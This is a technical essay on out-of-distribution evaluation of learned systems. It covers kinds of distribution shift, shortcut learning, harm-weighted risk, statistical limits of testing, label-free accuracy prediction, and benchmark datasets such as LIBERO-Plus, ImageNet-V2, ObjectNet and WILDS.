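# Out-of-distribution evaluation as risk management for learned systems

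## Distribution shift, failure regions and risk

Out-of-distribution evaluation tests a learned system on inputs deliberately chosen to differ from its training data. Developers more often use an in-distribution test, in which they set aside part of their data before training and measure the error rate on it afterwards to see how well the system handles similar data. The error rate can be far higher when people use the system with different cameras, patients or weather. Anyone deciding whether a system is safe enough to use therefore needs to know which changes it tolerates, how often such changes will occur and how much harm a mistake would do.

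π0 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. It succeeds in 94.2 percent of its attempts on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same tasks with one thing changed at a time. Moving the outside camera cut success to 15.8 percent, and starting the arm from a different pose cut it to 6.6 percent. Changing the lighting reduced it only to 79.6 percent.

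Newer models do better on average but still fail often under some changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents one that succeeds in 87.8 percent of attempts across all of the LIBERO-Plus changes, but in 60.9 percent when the camera is moved. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does just as well when the instruction is paraphrased, but succeeds in only 9.8 percent of attempts when the camera is moved. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and set-up (camera mounts, calibration, control rate, worn gripper pads) in five steps of severity. Across eight models, success fell from 93.2 percent with no change to 76.7 percent at the middle step and 50.9 percent at the most severe. These results are good evidence that the models depend on details of the set-up, but they all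 come from simulations, so they are a poor guide to how often a real arm would drop something in a workshop.

### Three kinds of shift

A learned system is trained on inputs X and correct answers Y drawn from a joint distribution P_tr(X, Y). The data it meets later come from P_te(X, Y). Distribution shift occurs when these two distributions differ. Testing on a random split of one dataset cannot reveal the shift, because both parts are samples of the same population. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) explains this problem for medicine. A second, independently collected dataset is a better check, but it can also miss a shift. For example, if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, both datasets will have too few of them.

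A joint distribution factors as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). In the idealised case, each common type of shift changes one factor in a product and leaves the other unchanged.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, P(Y|X), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons. A cartoon of a cat should still be labelled "cat", but the model was not trained on any cartoons.

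Label shift changes how often each answer occurs, P(Y), while each class looks the same as before, P(X|Y). *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) gives the example of a model trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the summer, when few patients have it, and then used in winter. As a hypothetical, if the model flags 90 percent of X-rays with pneumonia and 10 percent of those without, about 16 percent of its alarms are correct in a summer when 2 percent of patients have pneumonia. In a winter when 10 percent have it, half are correct. Dockès and colleagues point out that Bayes' rule can correct the model's probabilities here without retraining if the new frequency is known.

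Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so that the same input now calls for a different answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes patchy opacities on a chest X-ray that a radiologist might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. This type of shift is the hardest to notice because the inputs may show no sign of it. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which all "cats" become "dogs" overnight and vice versa. The pictures look the same as before, but every answer is now wrong, and only fresh labels would reveal the change.

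The type of shift to expect depends on the data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, report that covariate shift dominates in images and text, while concept shift is widespread in tables of records. They attribute this to tables often leaving out variables that matter. For example, two districts can contain people with identical entries but different incomes.

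The types also differ in what they require of an evaluator. Under label shift, the old error rates for each class remain valid and only need to be reweighted to match the new class frequencies. Under covariate shift, reweighting works only if the old data include some inputs of the new kind. Dockès and colleagues note that no set of weights will turn a dataset of men into one that includes women. Under concept shift, the old labels are no longer reliable, so someone has to label new data.

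Real changes are easy to misclassify. One of the faults that Cui and colleagues introduced rotates the frame in which the arm carries out its commands, as a bad calibration would. For a given arm position, the camera image is unchanged, but a different command is needed to succeed. The fault is therefore closely related to concept shift, even though it looks like a hardware problem. The distinction matters because extra training can help with one kind of change and not another. Cui and colleagues compared the model OpenVLA-OFT with a variant that had received extra training on LIBERO-Plus's altered scenes. With the camera in a new position, the variant succeeded in 78.7 percent of attempts, against 59.0 percent for the original. With the rotated frame, it did no better (66.3 against 67.3 percent).

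### Evaluation, detection and training

Out-of-distribution detection is different from out-of-distribution evaluation. A detector runs while the system is in use and flags inputs that do not resemble the training data, so that a person or a fallback can take over. A good detector does not make the underlying model more accurate. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) measures detection and performance under distribution shift separately, along with in-distribution accuracy, resistance to attack and calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right). It defines detection relative to the operational domain, the stated conditions for a system's use. Across more than 500 models, the five properties were largely independent, with a few exceptions that seemed specific to one dataset, so a high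 score on one is weak evidence about the others.

Most research on shift has tried to improve generalisation through training. Some methods train on data from several sources so that the model might cope with a new one. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on the worst distribution within a chosen set, and invariant learning looks for relations that hold in every environment. Yu and colleagues observe that none of these methods has brought a large improvement across all kinds of shift, and they doubt that one model can handle them all. Their main argument for evaluation is that if no model is robust everywhere, it is useful to know where a given model is robust. Evaluation is also an option when retraining is impossible. For example, a hospital with too few cases of a rare disease to retrain a model may still be able to learn which patients the model serves well.

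"Out of distribution" describes a relation between a test and a model, which is easy to forget once a test has a name and a leaderboard. Images from a moved camera are new to OpenVLA-OFT but familiar to the related model that had the extra training. For large pretrained models, it may be impossible to establish whether a test is out-of-distribution, since part of it could already be in the pretraining data, and Yu and colleagues call the design of a fair test for such models an open problem. Usage of the term also varies. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) counts text that an attacker has altered as out-of-distribution, although an attacker picks inputs because the model fails on them, whereas weather and worn lenses alter inputs regardless of whether the model fails.

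### Safe and risky input regions

Yu and colleagues give evaluation two goals. The first is to determine whether a model generalises well under distribution shift, which an overall score can express. The second is to find where it generalises well, by identifying the safe and risky regions of input for that model. They sort existing methods into three paradigms according to the test data available.

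If an evaluator has labelled data from the new conditions, they can measure the system's error directly, which is called performance testing. Most of the work is in obtaining the data, by collecting new examples, generating them or using adversarial filtering, which keeps the examples that chosen models get wrong.

People deciding whether to use a model in a new setting often have inputs but no labels. Yu and colleagues imagine a hospital in Guangzhou that is considering a diagnostic model trained on patients in Beijing and Shanghai, and that has plenty of images but no diagnoses for them. Performance prediction tries to estimate the model's error without those labels. One method, average threshold confidence, starts from data where the error rate is known and finds the confidence level below which that same share of inputs falls. If the model errs on 5 percent of familiar images, the threshold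 is set so that 5 percent of them fall below it. If 12 percent of the Guangzhou images fall below that threshold, the predicted error is 12 percent. The method depends on confidence dropping when accuracy does. Yu and colleagues warn that it often does not, because a model that has learned a spurious correlation can remain confident in exactly the cases it gets wrong. Other methods measure how often separately trained models agree, which tracks accuracy under many shifts but fails under some.

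With no test data of any kind, what remains is to characterise the model's intrinsic properties. One such measure asks how far the data would have to move before the average loss reached a limit t:

I_t = inf { D_KL(Q ‖ P_tr) : E_Q[ℓ] ≥ t }

Here Q ranges over possible new distributions, ℓ is the loss on a single input, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A small I_t means that a slight change in the mix of inputs can push the error over the limit. Another measure is the highest average loss among subgroups that make up at least a share α of the data. Both are useful for comparing models, but neither can be used to predict which Q will occur. For some of the properties in this family, even the direction of the effect is in dispute. Several studies link better generalisation to "flat" solutions, where small changes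 to the model's parameters barely raise the loss, but another that Yu and colleagues cite found the opposite under shift.

### Failure regions and shortcuts

A failure region is a set of inputs that someone can describe and on which the model's error rate is much higher than its average. An operator can act on a description such as "anything after the camera has been knocked", but can do little with a folder of 500 misclassified images. Failure regions differ between models. In Cui and colleagues' results, the model X-VLA succeeds in 96.8 percent of attempts with the rotated command frame but in 29.5 percent with the camera in a new position. Cosmos Policy succeeds in 77.4 percent of attempts with the camera moved but in 41.9 percent when the control loop runs at an unfamiliar rate.

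Many failure regions come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, and for healthy comparison it collected blood from university students. A classifier could have distinguished the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels and diet, but these would not separate sick from healthy among the older men the test was for. The book also describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The engine drew every roadside with the same texture, so the detector learned the texture and failed badly in a real car.

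A shortcut can make a model look robust. Fei and colleagues found that rewording the instruction hurt most robot models, and OpenVLA-OFT in particular, less than they had expected. So they removed the instruction altogether, and on one group of tasks the success rate hardly changed. They then changed the target object in the instruction, asking for the tomato sauce where the original task had asked for the alphabet soup. Success fell nearly to zero and the arm tended to carry out the original task, which showed that the model had coped with rewording because it was largely ignoring the instruction.

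Training can reward this sort of thing, as a small synthetic example in Yu and colleagues' survey makes clear. Let E be a number that characterises the environment. A cause X₁ has variance E². The quantity to predict is Y = X₁ plus noise of variance E². A second feature is an after-effect, X₂ = Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction from both features works out as

(X₁ + E²X₂) / (1 + E²)

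so the weight on the after-effect depends on the environment. With E = 3 in training, the model puts nine tenths of its weight on X₂ and gets a mean squared error of 0.9, where X₁ alone would give 9. Held-out data from the same environment will confirm that this is the best rule available. Now move the model to an environment with E = 0.1. Its error is about 0.81, where X₁ alone would give 0.01, and a rule that ignored both features and always answered zero would give 0.02.

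### Risk as a weighted sum

In machine learning, "risk" usually means expected loss: the average, over everything the system might meet, of some measure of how wrong its answer is. For decisions about use, the loss has to be harm. Divide the inputs into kinds, numbered k, and let exposure e_k be the share of inputs in use that are of kind k, f_k the failure rate on that kind, and h_k the harm per failure. Then the expected harm per input is

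R = Σ_k e_k × f_k × h_k

A hypothetical camera system that detects pedestrians errs on 1 percent of images in daylight, 10 percent in snow and 40 percent in fog. For now, the example counts only errors. The table gives each condition's share in two places and, after the arrow, its contribution to the overall error in percentage points.

| | Daylight | Snow | Fog | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
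| Error rate | 1% | 10% | 40% | |
| First place | 95% → 0.95 | 4% → 0.40 | 1% → 0.40 | 1.75% |
| Second place | 70% → 0.70 | 10% → 1.00 | 20% → 8.00 | 9.70% |

The overall error is more than five times as high in the second location, though the model has not changed. An in-distribution test in the first location would correctly measure the error there as 1.75 percent. But only about ten in every thousand test images would be foggy, too few to precisely estimate the 40 percent error rate on foggy images, which matters much more in the second location.

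Harms are seldom equal. Suppose a missed pedestrian costs 1 unit in daylight, 5 in snow, where the car needs longer to stop, and 20 in fog, where the driver is unlikely to see the danger in time. Per thousand inputs the expected harm is then 109.5 units in the first place and 1,657 in the second, a fifteenfold difference. Even in the first place, fog makes up 1 percent of the inputs, 23 percent of the errors and 73 percent of the harm. (Harm could run the other way, if drivers slow down enough in fog.)

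The sum can also reverse a choice between models. A rival with error rates of 2, 5 and 10 percent has an overall error of 2.2 percent at the first place, so the original does better on the ordinary test. With the same harms, however, the rival causes 49 units of harm per thousand inputs there, compared with 109.5 for the original. At the second place, it causes 439, compared with 1,657.

Out-of-distribution evaluation supplies only the failure rates, f_k. Exposure has to come from records or forecasts of use, and estimates of harm from people who know the setting. The calculation also assumes that fog in the second place is similar to fog in the first, so that the 40 percent failure rate still applies. If the fog is thicker there, the kinds are too coarse and the result is too low.

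An overall score on an out-of-distribution test is a weighted sum of this form, with weights chosen by the test's builders. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that succeeds in 96.75 percent of attempts on ordinary LIBERO and about 80 percent on LIBERO-Plus. The second figure combines success rates of 65.67 percent with changed cameras, 60.77 percent with changed starting poses, 94.92 percent with changed lighting, and the rates for several other categories, each weighted by its number of variants in the benchmark. That figure is probably too pessimistic for an arm in a closed cell with a fixed camera and starting pose, and may be too optimistic for one on a shop floor where people often bump into the camera stand.

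## What theory says a finite test can show

Each failure rate in a weighted sum of this kind comes from a finite number of tests on kinds of input that someone thought to include. For any model f and any test set, we can define a second model g that gives the same answers as f on every test input and wrong answers everywhere else. The two get the same score, so the score alone is no reason to trust f more than g.

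In-distribution testing avoids this problem by assuming that the test inputs are a fresh random sample of what the model will meet. A model that fails on many of those inputs is then very unlikely to pass, because the sample would almost certainly include some of the inputs it fails on. Once the data shift, the assumption is false, and even unlimited in-distribution testing would not fix that. For example, two models can agree on every photograph that a daytime camera could take and still disagree on photographs taken at night. Yu and colleagues therefore hold that any claim about new data has to restrict the type and degree of the shift.

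The simplest restriction is on how much of the data is new. Suppose at most a share δ of the inputs in use are unfamiliar and the rest are like the test data, on which the model's error rate is e. The error rate in use is then at most (1 − δ)e + δ. With e at 1 percent and δ at 5 percent, the limit is 5.95 percent. Five percentage points of that come from counting the model as wrong on every unfamiliar input, since the test contains no information about those inputs.

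Another restriction is on how far each input can move. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) studies a form of regression that predicts a band in which the outcome should fall. The user specifies a region A of possible changes to a data point. The paper then derives upper and lower bounds on the probability that some change within A would push a fresh data point outside the band. Computing these bounds requires only the training data, and they hold for almost any distribution the data come from and for any A the user chooses. However, the theorem does not guarantee that a real sensor fault will stay inside A.

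### A shortcut that ordinary tests reward

Yu and colleagues' survey borrows its regression example with a cause and an after-effect from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019). If s is the variance that characterises the environment (E² in the survey's version), least-squares regression gives the cause X₁ a weight of 1/(s+1) and the after-effect X₂ a weight of s/(s+1). When s is large, X₁ predicts the outcome Y poorly and X₂ predicts it well, so the regression relies mostly on X₂.

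If we replace the after-effect X₂ with random numbers that have the same mean and variance but no relation to Y, the fitted rule's mean squared error becomes s + (s/(s+1))²(3s+1).

| | s = 1 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the cause | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Weight on the after-effect | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Error of the fitted rule, after-effect intact | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Error of the fitted rule, after-effect decoupled | 2.0 | 35.6 |
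| Error using the cause alone, in either case | 1 | 10 |
| Error when always answering zero | 2 | 20 |

At s = 10, the fitted rule has about an eleventh of the error of the cause alone, as long as the after-effect tracks the outcome. Once it stops tracking the outcome, the rule is much worse than always answering zero, and its error has no upper bound. In one environment that Arjovsky and colleagues allow, X₂ is fixed at a million, and the rule fitted at s = 10 has a squared error of more than 800 billion. Only the rule that uses the cause alone has bounded error across all their environments.

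More test data from the same environment would only make the estimate of 0.91 more precise. A second environment is more useful. At s = 20, the regression weight on the after-effect is 0.95, and a weight that changes between environments is a warning that the relation may not last. Regression on the cause alone gives a weight of 1 in both environments. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of shuffling data from several sources before splitting them into training and test sets, which destroys the evidence of what varied between sources. Evaluators can preserve that evidence with little effort by recording where each example came from. However, the example makes the method look easier than it is, because its inputs are already separated into a cause and an after-effect, while the contents of a photograph are not.

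### Two ways of bounding the shift

If a shift changes only how common certain known groups are, and the error rate within each group stays the same, the error in the new setting is the average of the old group errors, weighted by the new shares. Calculating it requires labelled examples from every group and an estimate of the new shares. If the new shares are unknown, the error of the worst group is an upper limit, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest value.

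Importance weighting extends the idea to data without ready-made groups. It weights each labelled example by how common such inputs are in the new data divided by how common they were in the old. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this assumes P(Y|X) is unchanged. It also describes a variant that computes the weights from slices, subsets of the data that share some property relevant to the model's errors, so that the frequency of every combination of features need not be estimated. The paper focuses on cases where the population changes and the data also become faulty, which the usual assumptions do not cover.

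A reweighted estimate can also depend on very few examples. If the hypothetical pedestrian detector is tested on a thousand images from the first place, about ten of them will be foggy. Predicting its error in the second place requires counting each foggy image twenty times, so one more mistake among them would raise the predicted overall error by two percentage points.

A harder problem is that the known groups may all share the same shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, training for the worst of several known environments amounts to training on some weighted mixture of them. In their example with s = 10 and s = 20, training on any mixture puts a weight of between 0.91 and 0.95 on the after-effect. The resulting rule has an error below 1 in both environments, compared with 10 and 20 for the rule that uses only the cause. An evaluator who compared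 the rules by their worst known group would therefore choose the one that fails when the after-effect is decoupled from the outcome.

The second approach does not need a list of groups. It considers every subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the tested population P and takes the highest average loss among them:

W_α = sup { E_Q[ℓ] : P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′ }

Here Q is the subpopulation, Q′ is the rest of the population, and ℓ is the loss on a single input. Equivalently, no kind of input may become more than 1/α times as common as it was in the test.

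The answer depends heavily on what may define a subpopulation. If anything may, including the model's own mistakes, the worst subpopulation contains all the mistakes, and its error rate is the overall rate divided by α, capped at 100 percent. The pedestrian detector's overall error is 1.75 percent in the first of the two places, so for α = 5 percent the limit is 35 percent. If only weather may define a subpopulation, the worst one consists of all the snow and fog, and the limit is 16 percent. The second place falls within the permitted range, because fog is exactly twenty times as common there and every other condition has increased by less. The detector's actual error there is 9.7 percent. Both limits are valid, but someone who relied on the 35 percent limit might reject a usable system. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) similarly consider training methods that optimise for the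 worst distribution near the training data too pessimistic.

The limit can also be far too low, because a subpopulation contains only what the population contains. If the population has only daytime images, no subpopulation will include a night-time one, however small α is. The method also needs an error estimate for each kind of input that might define a subpopulation, and with many attributes, most combinations will have few or no examples. Someone also has to choose α, which means guessing how large the shift will be.

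### How many tests a low failure rate requires

Set the shift aside for a moment and suppose that the tests really are independent draws from the inputs in use, each with the same probability p of failure. The chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system passes all n tests, the highest failure rate p that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would give the system a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 tests without a failure support a claim of at most 1 failure in 100, and a claim of at most 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

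By the same formula, a system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100,000 uses.

The n in this calculation counts independent tests of the relevant kind. A thousand video frames from one drive on one foggy morning are closer to a single test of fog than to a thousand. If a test set of 1,000 images includes ten with fog and the model gets everything right, the bound for the whole set is 0.3 percent, but for fog alone it is 26 percent. Distribution shift loosens the bound further. If some inputs may be up to twenty times as common in use as in the test, 3/n becomes 60/n, and 300,000 tests without a failure give a bound of only 1 in 5,000.

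For systems on which lives depend, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical requirement for such software, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. At that rate, one copy would run for over 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and a single observed failure is poor statistical evidence.

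They also considered extrapolation, in which engineers fix bugs as they find them and project the falling failure rate forward. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

The testing time required depends on how often the system receives an input in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a month, which testers could run in a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days to reach its expected first failure. Many learned classifiers are closer to this system than to a flight controller with ten inputs a second. But the calculation leaves out the time needed to check each answer, which Butler and Finelli say often exceeds the running time. For a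 diagnostic model, an expert would have to check the answer for every image.

Their paper is old and concerns conventional software, but its arithmetic does not depend on how the program was produced. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that we can scientifically justify claims of only relatively modest reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest of its safety integrity levels, yet another part of the standard says that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

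How many inputs a system will process also affects which measure of risk is useful. In *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vasiliuk (2025) argues that average risk understates rare, severe failures, since a single one can destroy trust in a model. Vasiliuk proposes using the expected maximum instead, which is the largest single loss to expect over a given number of inputs. Suppose that 1 percent of ordinary inputs lead to an error with a loss of 1 unit, and that 1 input in 200,000 is an outlier on which the model fails with a loss of 1,000 units. The average loss is 0.015 units per input however long the system runs, but the expected largest loss rises from about 1.1 units over 100 inputs to about 993 over a million.

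This is a good reason to treat a model that a clinic will use a hundred times differently from one that a phone company will run a million times a day. It does not always favour work on outliers. In Vasiliuk's analysis of popular image benchmarks, ordinary in-distribution errors often dominated the overall risk, and once a model is robust enough to outliers, a detector for them becomes redundant. The maximum also counts ten disasters the same as one, so an operator who could survive one but not ten needs the sum as well.

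### Predicting accuracy without labels

Large tests are often expensive because their inputs must be labelled, so predicting a model's accuracy from unlabelled data is appealing. The confidence-threshold method does this by counting the new inputs on which the model's confidence falls below a level set on familiar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues introduced the method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) and found its estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of image and text datasets.

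Agreement methods estimate error without labels by comparing several models. If two models each get 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 18 percent of the questions. An evaluator can measure the disagreement and calculate the error rate from it. In practice the mistakes are not independent, so one common version fits a line relating agreement on familiar data to agreement on new data across many models, and assumes that accuracy follows the same line. This version builds on an observed correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on new data. But models that all learned the same shortcut can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to backup software. Engineers had assumed that separately written versions of a program would fail independently, but experiments gave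 no good grounds for that assumption.

Garg and colleagues prove that every method for estimating accuracy from unlabelled new data depends on an assumption about the shift. Suppose an evaluator has perfect knowledge of the old distribution of inputs and labels and of the new distribution of inputs. The evaluator can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data if and only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, leaves just one possible P(Y|X) for the new data. If it leaves two, some classifier's accuracy differs between them. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so no method can be right in both. Estimating accuracy for any classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier for the new data.

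Their illustration uses two overlapping bell curves, but a hypothetical example with two hospitals is simpler. Half the patients at the old hospital are ill. A mark appears on the scans of 90 percent of ill patients and 30 percent of healthy ones, and a model diagnoses illness whenever it finds the mark, so its error rate there is 20 percent. At the new hospital, the mark appears on 36 percent of scans, compared with 60 percent at the old one, and there are no diagnoses to check the model against.

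If this is label shift, the mark is as common within each class as before, so 10 percent of the new patients must be ill, and the model's error rate is 28 percent. If it is covariate shift, the probability of illness is still 75 percent for a patient with the mark and 12.5 percent for a patient without it, so 35 percent of the new patients are ill and the error rate is 17 percent. The same scans are therefore consistent with the model having got worse or better. A doctor might know which kind of shift is more plausible, but only from information other than the scans.

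The impossibility result leaves open whether real shifts satisfy the assumptions. *ODP-Bench* tested ten prediction methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance, where 1 means a method put the models in the right order and a negative value means it tended to reverse them. It counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

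| Test data | What changed | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption of images | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital supplying tissue images | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Only blond men, rare in training | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
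| CheXpert | Only one demographic group of ill patients | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Earlier studies had mostly used artificial corruptions, where many of the methods do well, although only two of the ten were effective on the corrupted images in TinyImageNet-C. The worst results came from groups that contradict a shortcut. In CelebA's training photographs, most blond people are women, and the models tend to label blond men as not blond with high confidence. To check that the shortcut was to blame, another dataset, PACS, was split into its seven categories, which creates small groups without a shortcut. On these groups, the confidence threshold achieved correlations between 0.74 and 0.88. A hospital that chose among models by their agreement on data like CheXpert's would tend to pick the worse ones.

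Rank correlation is also a lenient standard for anyone deciding whether to use a particular model, since a method could rank models perfectly and still overstate every accuracy by 20 percentage points. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) measured this error over 197 shifts in photographs and skin-lesion images. The confidence threshold's accuracy estimates were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class reduced the error to 3.5 points, and a variant that first rescaled the model's confidence reduced it to 2.9.

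Those averages would be good enough for many decisions. But on a test set containing only the two rarest of the ten classes in the training data, the average error across the four methods compared was 27.0 points with a single setting for all classes and 21.7 with separate ones. Models trained on unbalanced data often mistake rare classes for common ones and are overconfident when they predict a common class, so their confidence is least informative in the cases where they fail most.

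One response is to use outside information. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine the model's predictions with those of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and measure how closely the original model agrees with the combination. They report substantial improvements over methods that use only the model's own outputs. The approach assumes that the foundation model does not share the original's mistakes, which an evaluator cannot confirm from unlabelled data. Labelling a random sample from the new setting removes the need for this assumption. With 400 labels, an evaluator can estimate the error rate there to within about five percentage points at 95 percent confidence, whatever kind of shift produced the data.

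## Test sets collected from new sources

A few hundred labels from one hospital can be enough to determine how well a model works there. To compare many models, researchers build larger test sets from labelled data from a different place, time, device or population. They run trained models, without modifying them, on this data and compare the scores with those from the ordinary test.

The gap between a model's scores on the old and new test sets can be hard to interpret. The new examples could be harder for every model, including one trained on data just like them. The new labels could be less accurate. And if researchers have spent years tuning models against the old test set, the old scores may be too high.

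### ImageNet-V2

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and for about a decade it was the standard test for image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the process used to build it as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at about the same time as the originals. They hired workers on the same crowdsourcing platform, showed them grids of 48 candidate images and asked them to pick the ones that belonged to a category. The resulting test set, ImageNet-V2, has 10,000 images, ten for each category.

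Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9 to 72.2 percent, and AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, went from 56.5 to 44.0 percent. Chance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 images the sampling error is at most about one point. Years of tuning to the old test set probably cannot explain it either. If they had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Across all the models, the new accuracy was close to

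acc_new = 1.11 × acc_old − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by the same amount. Their leading explanation is that the new photographs differ from the old ones in some way, despite all the effort to match them.

They also showed that a small change in how images are selected can change the scores. They built three versions of the test set from the same pool of candidates, differing only in how often workers had to have picked an image for it to be included.

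| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked the image | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Recht and colleagues checked the labels in all three versions by hand, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the top and bottom rows. That is about the same as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. This should worry anyone who quotes an accuracy as if it were a fixed property of a model.

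The shares in the table do not explain the original drop, because workers picked the old test images 71 percent of the time, almost the same share as in the first row. These shares are estimates from about ten workers per image. Recht and colleagues suggest that object size, photo filters or unusual poses might be responsible, but they did not establish which. ImageNet-V2 is therefore good evidence of a real failure under a very mild shift, but it does not identify a failure region that an operator could avoid.

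### ObjectNet

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) chose the changes in *ObjectNet* deliberately. Photographs that people share online tend to show objects in typical places, the right way up and from a familiar angle, so a classifier can use the kitchen to recognise the teapot. To break these links, the researchers paid people to photograph household objects at home and randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. The worker's phone displayed a box in the required position over the camera image, and the worker lined the object up with it. Workers saw no example photographs, because an example might have led them to choose a typical-looking chair.

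In total, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images. In 23 percent of these, the worker had photographed a screen instead of a real object. The 50,000 images that passed the checks cover 313 categories, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. On these shared categories, Barbu and colleagues report a 40 to 45 percent drop in performance for well-known models released between 2012 and 2018.

Random assignment makes the room almost useless as a clue within ObjectNet, but it does not show how much of the drop came from the rooms, because the photographs also differ from ImageNet's in their cameras, their lighting and the particular objects people own. Researchers also disagree about how the images differ. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, often against fairly plain backgrounds. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes the images as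 more cluttered than ImageNet's and expects models trained on isolated objects to do better. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the original experiment for giving whole scenes with several objects to models built to name only one. These problems probably account for some of the drop, but not all of it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, mention a reanalysis that allowed for possible labelling problems and still found a substantial drop.

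ObjectNet labels each image with its room, viewpoint and rotation, so an evaluator can score each condition separately. These labels are more useful for risk assessment than the overall score, which gives an upside-down chair about the same weight as an upright one, although few household robots will encounter the two equally often. ObjectNet also leaves out objects that workers could not easily or safely move, such as beds and fire alarms.

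### WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets in which the distribution shift comes from the application itself. The table shows six of them, and higher numbers are better in every row.

| Task | What is new in the test | Measure | In distribution | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
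| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | Camera | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Finding wheat heads in photographs of fields | Country | Accuracy | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Identifying land use from satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Estimating wealth from satellite images | Country | Correlation with surveys | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Detecting toxic comments | Focus on one demographic group at a time | Accuracy on the worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 |

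(The F1 score combines the share of animals of a species that the model finds with the share of its claims about that species that are correct. For the toxic comments, the in-distribution figure is the average over all comments.)

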